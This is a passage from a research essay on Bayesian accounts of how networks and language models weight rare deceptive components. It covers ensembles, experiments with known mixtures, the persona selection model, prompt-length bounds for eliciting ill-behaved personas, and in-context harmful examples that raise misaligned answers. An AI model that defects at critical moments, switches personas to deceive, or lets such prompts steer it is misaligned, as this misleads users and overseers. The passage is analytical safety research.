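$$n^{\lambda_H-\lambda_D}$$

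If $\lambda_D$ is larger by 2, going from a thousand to a million examples cuts the ratio by a factor of a million, and if it is smaller by 2, the ratio grows by the same factor. This is compatible with the earlier result that ordinary data doesn't change the ratio, because that result applies to two exact rules. A region also contains many imprecise versions of its rule, and data eliminates more of them where $\lambda$ is larger. The theory doesn't determine which solution has the smaller coefficient.

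Hennick and De Baerdemacker use $\lambda$ to connect the posterior with SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) had already shown that SGD with a constant step size can approximately sample from a posterior, but the analysis assumed bowl-shaped minima, which neural networks generally lack. Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material. They derive a local long-run distribution that is a "tempered" posterior, with probabilities raised to a power that depends on how easily SGD can move through the region.

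To test this, they trained many identical small networks on an artificial dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of SGD solutions with its share under an approximate Bayesian sampler. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did. After the correction for accessibility, the divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. But they chose the correction's scale by checking its fit to the SGD results, which makes the close match less impressive. The theory also doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models.

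Standard singular learning theory has another limitation that matters for deception. It assumes that all data comes independently from one distribution, whereas a deceptive hypothesis defects on inputs unlike those in training. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound without this assumption. Let $L_n$ be the expected log loss, in bits, on the $n$th prediction. For any parameter setting $\theta^*$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$,

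$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\text{average}) \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\theta^*) + C(\theta^*,\epsilon)+N\epsilon$$

Here $2^{-C}$ is the share of the prior volume occupied by networks whose log-probabilities match those of $\theta^*$ to within $\epsilon$ on every possible input. The proof follows the one for the log-loss bound, with volumes in place of prior weights. If some network in the prior is a good predictor in new situations as well as old ones, the posterior average will eventually predict almost as well.

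The bound applies to the Bayesian average, not to a network that SGD has found. Like other bounds on total error, it doesn't limit when the errors occur. If $C$ were about 1.2 billion bits, as the volume estimate for Pythia 31M implies, the bound would allow about 180 million predictions with 99% probability on a false output.

Bushnaq also asks whether the prior of a neural network resembles a prior over programs with limited time and memory. If the two were close, switching from programs to networks would change learning about as much as switching programming languages, and arguments about deceptive programs would be easier to apply to networks. Bushnaq guesses that a learner over programs can do nearly as well as one over networks, but that the reverse fails for many architectures. For transformers that write out their reasoning, a proof was harder than expected.

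### Approximations that drop or keep a rare component

Even if training aims at the posterior average, an approximation to that average may lose a rare component. Let $p$ be the true posterior, with 99% on the honest hypothesis and 1% on the deceptive one, and let $q$ be an approximation that drops the deceptive one entirely. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.01 \text{ nats}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\infty$$

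A method that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is mode-seeking, because leaving a small component of $p$ out of $q$ adds almost nothing to the divergence. Variational inference, a common way to approximate posteriors, usually uses this direction, and so does the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A method that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is mass-covering, because $q$ has to give some probability to everything that $p$ does.

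Training a network to predict with log loss is mass-covering, but the pressure to represent a rare component accurately is weak. Shrinking the component from 1% to 0.01% raises the loss at a critical moment by about 0.036 nats. If one training input in a million is a critical moment, that adds $3.6\times10^{-8}$ nats to the average loss. If none are, the average loss doesn't change.

Many practical methods cover only a single mode of the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this a crude approximation for neural networks, because their loss has many separate low points. A deep ensemble covers more modes by training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains that such an ensemble would not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, since each member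 sits at a mode, but that it still outperforms variational inference. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared several methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a great deal of computation but samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. The ensembles' predictions were distinctly different from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but closer to them than the predictions of standard variational inference were.

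Suppose the 500-moment example used an ensemble of eight networks, each an independent draw with a 1% chance of being deceptive. The chance that at least one is deceptive is 7.7%. If one is, a system that samples from the average of the eight will almost certainly defect at some point. The expected number of defections overall is still five, because each deceptive member contributes only an eighth of the probability. If the system instead asks for help whenever its members disagree, it defects only if all eight are deceptive, which has probability $10^{-16}$.

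That last figure depends entirely on independence. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, use an identity that separates what disagreement can reveal from what it can't. For $K$ networks $q_k$ with average $\bar q$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar q)+\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is zero if all the networks agree. Researchers can detect disagreement without knowing the right answers, but not the error that the networks share. If all eight defect at the same moment with the same output, $\Delta$ is zero there and the ensemble gives no warning.

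### Two posteriors that are easy to confuse

The posterior discussed so far is over networks. A single trained network can also compute a posterior over the possible sources of its current input.

The networks that Hülskamp and colleagues study illustrate the distinction. Developers generate artificial datasets from a known prior over tasks and train a network to predict a missing label from the rest of each dataset. The trained network can then read a new dataset and output an approximate posterior average over tasks in one pass, with no change to its parameters. Uncertainty about which parameters training will produce is separate from this uncertainty about tasks.

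To test the internal posterior, the researchers trained networks on tasks simple enough for a compute-intensive sampling method to provide a reference answer. The networks came close to that answer, and most of the remaining gap was at dataset sizes that were rare in training. This matters for critical moments, which are rare by definition. Separately trained networks continued to disagree even at larger sizes, and averaging several of them consistently improved predictions in tests on 30 real datasets.

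The corresponding idea for language models is the latent posterior model. On this view, a language model assigns probabilities to the hidden processes that could have generated the text, such as authors and characters, and updates them as it processes more text.

| | Posterior over networks | Posterior over text-generating processes |
|---|---|---|
| Data that shifts the weights | Training examples | The prompt and the text so far |
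| When the weights reset | At a new training run | At each new conversation |
| 1% deceptive weight, 500 critical moments | 1% chance of 500 defections, if training is a single draw | 99.3% chance of at least one defection, if the prompts don't shift the weights |

A language model could be a single draw from the posterior over networks and still average over text-generating processes in every conversation. Mingard and colleagues' results therefore concern only the left-hand column, and a prompt that changes which character a model simulates is evidence only about the right-hand one. The two kinds of deceptive component also have different origins. Human text includes the writing of liars and schemers, so a network that predicts it accurately has to give them some weight. More accurate training would preserve this kind of component, whereas a deceptive hypothesis about the whole network would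 make the network's predictions wrong at the critical moment.

The separation isn't always clear. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers with a posterior at both levels. Training shifts weight between two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them, and each is itself a Bayesian predictor. A weighted average of the two strategies predicts a single network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training. In these experiments, at least, a strategy that loses most of its weight can still influence the network's output.

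## Experiments on transformers trained on known mixtures

Researchers cannot use ordinary text to check whether a language model learns posterior weights over text-generating processes, because nobody knows what the correct weights would be. They instead train small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on artificial data from mixtures they built themselves. They can then compute the exact posterior mixture for any input and compare the network's output with it.

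### Why next-token training should produce a posterior mixture

Suppose researchers make each training sequence in two steps. They draw a process $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$, then sample the whole sequence from $\nu$. A sequence then appears with probability $\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$. If the network gives the next token the probability $q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, its expected log loss on a sequence is

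$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]=\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\ln q(x_{1:n})\right]=\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[-\ln \xi(x_{1:n})\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,q)$$

The first step works because the next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence. In the last expression, only the divergence depends on the network, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $\xi$. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts each token with $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the posterior mixture.

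The network doesn't need information about the processes or Bayes' rule to make Bayesian forecasts. In the earlier example, a fair coin has a weight of 0.75 and a biased one has a weight of 0.25. If training sequences come from the two coins in those proportions, 67.3% of the sequences that begin with three heads continue with a fourth. A network that matches this frequency makes the same forecast as the Bayesian learner.

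Pedro Ortega and colleagues set out this equivalence in 2019. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma used the Bayesian view to explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. On their account, training gives the model a prior over latent concepts, the prompt provides evidence about which concept applies, and the model's continuation averages over the concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), Baker, Pathak and colleagues credit Xie's paper with introducing this view, the latent posterior model.

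The derivation assumes unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation. How closely real training approaches this ideal is what the experiments measure.

### Recovering the prior from a network's own output

Baker and colleagues trained two transformers. The first had one layer, and each of its training sequences was 2,000 flips of a single coin. They drew each coin's bias from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which favours coins that nearly always land the same way. The second had eight layers and learned from sequences of 0s and 1s in which the chance of each symbol depended on the one before it.

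To recover the prior, Baker and colleagues had each network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens from an empty prompt, then counted the symbols or the transitions between them. An exact posterior mixture in effect follows one component throughout each output, as proved earlier, so each long output reveals one draw from the network's implied prior. They showed the recovered distributions on the same plots as the true priors, along with distributions recovered by sampling from the exact Bayesian formula instead of the network. They treat the match as validating the method but report no numerical distance between the curves.

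This method is also likely to miss very rare components. A component with a weight of one in a million has only a 0.5% chance of appearing among 5,000 outputs.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover posteriors as well as priors by starting the generation from a prompt. In their simplest test, the true prior was uniform over coin biases and the prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior is centred near an 18% probability of a one, and the recovered posterior matched it closely.

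They then trained two-layer networks on $M$ equally likely tasks, drawn once from a smooth distribution over all possible tasks. The table shows how closely the networks match the exact posterior over the $M$ training tasks. The first two rows are for a network trained on eight tasks, and the last row is for one trained on four.

| Data | Parameters | Values of $M$ tried | Prompts from training tasks | Prompts from new tasks |
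|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball | about 118,000 | 1 to 4,096 | Match | Similar match |
| Linear regression with 8 inputs | about 3.5 million | 1 to 65,536 | Close match | No match |
| Markov chains with 10 states | about 100,000 | 4 to 2,048 | Match, but less clear | Similar match |

In the regression failure, the recovered posterior didn't match the posterior under the smooth distribution either. Aswadi and colleagues don't know why. The network may really differ from both posteriors, or the recovery method may fail in this case, since it requires the network's output to settle into a stable pattern over long sequences. They have no practical way to test whether it does.

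Matching predictions are weak evidence of matching weights. Two posteriors over a regression coefficient can have the same mean, and so give the same point prediction, even if one has a single peak and the other has several. Comparing average predictions could likewise miss a small, separate component.

The evidence that large language models are exact mixtures is weaker. If the order of observations doesn't matter, adding tokens sampled from an exact mixture to its context should leave its forecast unchanged on average. Aswadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fabian Falck and colleagues in which large language models failed this test. A Bayesian description can still be a useful approximation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one to Llama-3.1-8B, and the fitted description's predictions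 for held-out conditions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

### When networks merge their training tasks

With enough training tasks, transformers stop giving the exact Bayesian answer for their training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with eight inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. Their main network had eight layers. Each of the $M$ tasks was a fixed list of eight coefficients, and all tasks were equally likely.

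The best predictor for this training data averages the $M$ lists of coefficients, with more weight on those that fit the examples in the prompt. The alternative is ridge regression, which is the exact Bayesian answer when the coefficients are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the training tasks but can solve new ones.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of the predictor that memorises the tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, even though a lower training loss was possible. Training on more sequences moved the network towards the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and towards ridge regression if it was above.

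A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because the standard run of 128 million sequences would include about 3,900 for each of $2^{15}$ tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the result is still Bayesian if the prior also favours simple strategies. In their model, the ratio of the weights on memorising and generalising after $N$ training steps is given by

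$$\ln\frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising strategy's advantage in average training loss. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each needs. Memorising requires storing every task, so $K_M$ grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network generalises, but the loss term can become the larger of the two as $N$ grows.

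The researchers fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in each setting, then compared the model with transformers trained on urns, linear regression and a classification task. Across 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task size, the model's predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. The mean rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the mean agreement for classification was 0.92. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same shift in recovered posteriors. With 32 regression tasks, the network was first close to the generalising posterior and later moved to the memorising one.

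The good fit covers only sequences from the training tasks and only two strategies, and other data can require more strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares transformers trained on Markov chains with four Bayesian predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise. During training, the transformers' loss plateaued near the losses of particular predictors.

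The two groups disagree about what happens to a large number of tasks in the long run. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow movement towards memorising even with many urns, and their formula puts the crossover at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

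This time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and it can approach infinity if the two strategies give nearly the same outputs. Merging may therefore be temporary but still last longer than any realistic training run.

In the model, training sets the weights on the two strategies, which stay fixed throughout a prompt, while the weights on tasks inside each strategy change with every token. A deceptive strategy with a small fixed weight would therefore almost never complete the earlier 20-step plan. However, Wurgaft and colleagues compared predictions on sequences they supplied and didn't test whether the weights stay fixed when a network continues from its own output.

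### Posterior weights inside the network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for posterior weights in the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They trained transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal predictor of this data keeps a posterior over the hidden states, called a belief state, and updates it after every token.

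Their first process had three hidden states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together, the exact points form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the network's 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities, and the results closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

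The second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The final layer alone didn't contain all these distinctions, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

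An honest and a deceptive hypothesis also agree on the next token but disagree about a later one, so a network can in principle track this difference. In this experiment, though, the difference affected tokens in the training data, and tracking it reduced the loss. If a defection never occurs in training, log loss does not reward the network for representing it.

The method would also be hard to use on an unknown deceptive component, because the regression requires the correct belief states as training targets, and nobody has those for such a component. The regression is insensitive to small weights, since estimating a weight of 0.01% as zero adds only $10^{-8}$ to the squared error. Both experiments measured beliefs about hidden states within one process. A mixture of processes can be written as a single hidden Markov model whose states fall into separate groups, but neither process had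 that structure.

### What happens to a rare component

None of these experiments gave one process a much lower weight than the others. Aswadi and colleagues used weights as small as one in 65,536, but they gave that weight to all 65,536 tasks. The experiments therefore don't directly show whether a network keeps a single rare process, merges it with others or drops it.

Raventós and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Their network treated tasks as separate when there were 64 of them, each with a weight of about 1.6%, but replaced them with a smooth prior when there were more than $2^{15}$, each with a weight below 0.003%. More layers or wider embeddings raised the number of tasks at which this switch happened, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered it. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, and that the fitted complexity exponent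 $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. Larger networks should therefore keep rarer tasks separate, although language models are thousands of times larger than any network whose size is given above.

Merging had little cost in these experiments because the tasks resembled one another. A smooth prior over regression coefficients predicts every training task fairly well. A rare process that is unlike everything else has no such neighbours, so the network would have to learn it separately or do badly on its sequences. Suppose the process $D$ has weight $\epsilon$ and $R$ is the mixture of all the others. Leaving $D$ out raises the expected loss per sequence by at most

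$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,R)$$

With $\epsilon=2^{-15}$ and a divergence of 50 nats, that is about 0.0015 nats. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes competition between whole strategies, so applying it to a single rare process is only a guess. If it did apply, with $\Delta L$ proportional to $\epsilon$, the time needed to learn the process would grow as $\epsilon^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a process ten times as rare would take 100 times as long to learn.

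Merging also wouldn't necessarily make a rare harmful process safe. The networks that merged their regression tasks could solve new ones because the smooth prior gives weight to tasks that were never in the training data. A network that merged several similar harmful processes might likewise give some weight to harmful behaviour that was not in its training data.

Researchers built the training data for all of these networks as a mixture, whereas human text comes with no list of processes and weights. None of the mixtures contained a component that imitated another before diverging from it. The urns, regression tasks and Markov chains differed from the start of each sequence, so a few observations were usually enough to shift the weights, but a deceptive component would leave the weights unchanged until it defected.

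A small experiment could test part of this by training networks on a mixture in which one sequence in 10,000 comes from a process that copies another for several hundred tokens and then departs from it at a recognisable signal. If the signal is equally common under both processes, the exact posterior mixture gives the departure a probability of one in 10,000 relative to the process it copies. Researchers could then compare this figure with the probability that networks of different sizes give the departure.

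## Experiments on context as evidence about which persona is speaking

A network must model the speaker to predict a speech or forum thread well, so researchers who apply the mixture model to full-sized language models often treat personas as the components. A persona is a character with its own traits and aims that a language model can simulate. If the mixture model is right, a prompt is evidence about which persona is speaking, and a persona that starts with very little weight can dominate the mixture when the prompt favours it strongly enough.

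### The persona selection model

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this idea to AI assistants such as Claude. A forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, states it as four claims:

1. Pretraining on human text teaches a language model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what "the Assistant" is like.
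2. Post-training on conversations between users and the Assistant acts as evidence. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predict the Assistant's answers in those conversations and lowers the weight of the others.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the context of each conversation continues to affect which version of the Assistant the model simulates.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the AI system behaves.

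The first claim has some direct support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's activations that correspond to personas, including an "evil" one. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, these directions appeared early in pretraining and remained stable.

The second claim explains why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned more broadly. A character who plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, the same output is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear. Changing the prior seems to offer little protection against such evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining data portrayed AI more favourably started out better behaved, but they still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain.

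Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona, that the model always stays in character, or that it simulates characters perfectly. They also leave open whether personas explain all of an AI system's behaviour. Views on this range from the "shoggoth" view, that the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, to the "operating system" view, that the network has no aims and merely runs the simulation.

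Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that post-training is just Bayesian conditioning. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with "heads", which meant the preferred task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so a change only in its beliefs about the Assistant wouldn't explain the biased coin. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but they think several other explanations also fit.

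Their essay gives an example of how a model can deceive without any of its personas lying. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics. In the second case neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.

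Searching for a deceptive component would miss the deception in this example, because every component is honest. The system deceives its users through a learned rule for choosing personas, which produces the switch. Bayes' rule wouldn't produce it, because a question about the Olympics is not evidence that Bob is speaking.

Marks and colleagues also describe a model that simulates a story in which the Assistant is an unwitting sleeper agent. The character is sincere and plans nothing, but it turns at some point in the story. A hypothesis about such a story could therefore act as a deceptive hypothesis.

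### How much context a rare component needs

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculate how long a prompt must be to bring out a rare, badly behaved component. They write the model's distribution over texts as

$$P=\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

where $P_-$ is the ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is the rest, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the expected score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$.

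The distinguishability rate $\beta$ measures how quickly text from $P_-$ gives itself away. For a text $s$ of any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]>\beta$$

so each further sentence adds more than $\beta$ nats, on average, to the log of the Bayes factor in favour of $P_-$. The theorem is that for any $\epsilon>0$, some prompt of

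$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

Over $n$ sentences, the average log Bayes factor exceeds $\beta n$, so at least one text has a Bayes factor above $e^{\beta n}$. After that text, the weight of $P_+$ is at most $e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$. Scores span a range of 2, so $P_+$ can raise the expected score by at most $2e^{-\beta n}/\alpha$. Setting this bound equal to $\epsilon$ gives the formula with $\ln 2$ in place of the slightly looser $\ln 4$.

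Suppose that $\alpha$ is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\beta$ is 0.5 nats per sentence. Then $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 13.9 nats, so it takes about 28 sentences to bring the ill-behaved part to even odds. Bringing the expected score to within 0.1 of $\gamma$ takes another 3.7 nats, or about 35 sentences in total. The table gives the number of sentences needed for even odds, $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$.

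| Initial weight $\alpha$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9 | 92 | No limit |
| $2^{-20}$ | 3 | 28 | 277 | No limit |
| $2^{-100}$ | 14 | 139 | 1,386 | No limit |

Making the component rarer gives little protection. With $\beta=0.5$, halving the component's weight $\alpha$ adds only 1.4 sentences to the required prompt, while reducing $\beta$ by a factor of ten makes the prompt ten times as long.

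The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The model's probabilities for whole texts, and not just for the next sentence, form an exact mixture, so a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule.
- The weight $\alpha$ is above zero.
- The rate $\beta$ stays above some positive number however long the prompt becomes. If it shrinks towards zero, the required length may no longer grow logarithmically with $1/\alpha$.
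- The ill-behaved part remains ill-behaved after every possible prompt.
- Each sentence has one correct behaviour score. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, not a long answer or a plan.
- The prompt is text that $P_-$ would itself produce. The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but constructing it this way requires access to $P_-$ or a good substitute.
- The model's parameters don't change, and the prompt fits into its context window.

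By also assuming a limit on how much the log Bayes factor varies, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts from $P_-$ work. Choosing the best-behaved of $k$ answers adds only $\ln k/\beta$ sentences to the required length, or about nine for 100 answers in the example. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user must supply more text.

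Nobody can extract the true components of a language model, so Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities in the theorem by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and using it as a substitute for $P_-$. For one behaviour, a lack of agreeableness, they estimated $\beta$ at about 20 nats per sentence. The fitted value of $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ was about three sentences, close to the number of sentences that changed the model's behaviour. For the behaviours they tested, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30, which corresponds to weights $\alpha$ between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

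I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the exact weights, because a model that isn't a mixture could also differ from a badly behaved copy at first and then imitate it after a few sentences.

The pretrained version had a $\beta$ about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. For example, if training raised $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 10 to 20 and $\beta$ from 4 to 20, the prompt needed for even odds would shrink from 2.5 sentences to one.

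### Sudden changes of persona

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about whether an effective prompt exists. Bigelow and colleagues measured how a model's behaviour changes as examples of a persona accumulate in its context. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, after filling the context with up to 128 such questions answered as the persona would. The five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning.

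They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations. They computed each vector from the average difference in activations between answers that matched the persona and answers that didn't. If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering, their formula for the probability $p$ of an answer that matches the persona is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+am+gN^{1-\kappa}$$

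Here $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $a$ is the effect of steering, $g$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\kappa$ determines how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the context contains, so it acts like a change in the prior, while examples act as evidence.

Suppose that $b=-6$, $g=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$ (invented numbers), and that steering adds 2 to the log odds.

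| Examples in context | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The log odds change smoothly, but the probability stays low for a while and then rises quickly. The persona becomes more likely than not at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{b+am}{g}\right)^{1/(1-\kappa)}$$

which is 36 examples without steering and 16 with it. A small change in the prior can therefore determine whether a prompt of a given length brings out the persona.

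Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others. The predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, about as well as for Llama-3.1-8B. For the crossover point $N^*$, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B closely, but that model began to match the personas after only a few examples.

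Many S-shaped curves with four adjustable constants would fit data like these. Better evidence for the Bayesian account is that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds, as evidence and a prior should. They add this way only under moderate steering, since very strong steering pushed the answers towards a 50–50 split. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and includes only two possibilities, the persona and everything else.

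An ideal Bayesian comparing two fixed rules would gain the same amount of evidence, on average, from each independent example, so the log odds would rise linearly. The invented case above would then need six examples to reach even odds instead of 36. Earlier experiments with many examples in context found that a model's surprisal at the next example falls as a power of the number of preceding examples. Bigelow and colleagues build this pattern into their formula. If the $N$th example contributes evidence in proportion to $N^{-\kappa}$, the total grows as $N^{1-\kappa}$.

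That describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that "everything else" includes other characters who would give many of the same answers. As their share of it grows, each new example does less to distinguish the persona from the alternatives.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for the same shift inside Llama-3.1-8B. They described the network's activations as a weighted average of three persona vectors. As the number of statements by one persona rose from 0 to 128, that persona's weight rose from one third to 0.95. They call this qualitative evidence, because nobody knows the correct posterior. A fit with only three personas also can't reveal a fourth that has little weight.

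### Harmful examples that affect unrelated answers

If examples reveal a persona, bad advice on one topic should also change a model's answers on other topics. Nikita Afonin and colleagues found that this can happen without any change to the model's parameters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the effect depends on who appears to have given the advice.

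Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a broad set of questions with eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in its context. Another model judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. The last two rows come from a separate experiment.

| Content of the context | Presentation | Finance | Sports |
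|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Examples of the Assistant's answers | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Harmful advice | Documents to consult | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Harmful advice | Documents, with a request to continue the same behaviour | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice of the same length | Documents, with the same request | 0% | 0% |

This fits the persona view fairly well. Reckless advice is evidence about the Assistant's character when the Assistant gives it, but much weaker evidence when it appears in a document. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, $\beta$ depends on whom the model attributes the text to. However, Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model that continues earlier behaviour will behave harmfully only if that behaviour was harmful.

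The effect also varied between models. Presenting the financial advice as examples instead of documents raised Grok 4.1's rate by 10.9 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues asked Grok to continue earlier behaviour, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the bad financial advice came from the Assistant's earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time if a software tool had returned it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect of presentation. A harmful persona may have less weight in these models, or their training may have taught them not to treat such examples as evidence about the Assistant. The rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

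More examples didn't always make the effect stronger. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, every example that matches the persona raises the persona's probability, so the formula doesn't allow for this decline. A mixture with more components might allow for it if a long run of harmful examples is also evidence that someone is attacking the model.

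Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that exact rates in this field depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, human raters who didn't know how the advice had been presented found nearly the same gap as the model judge.

### A persona that imitates the honest one

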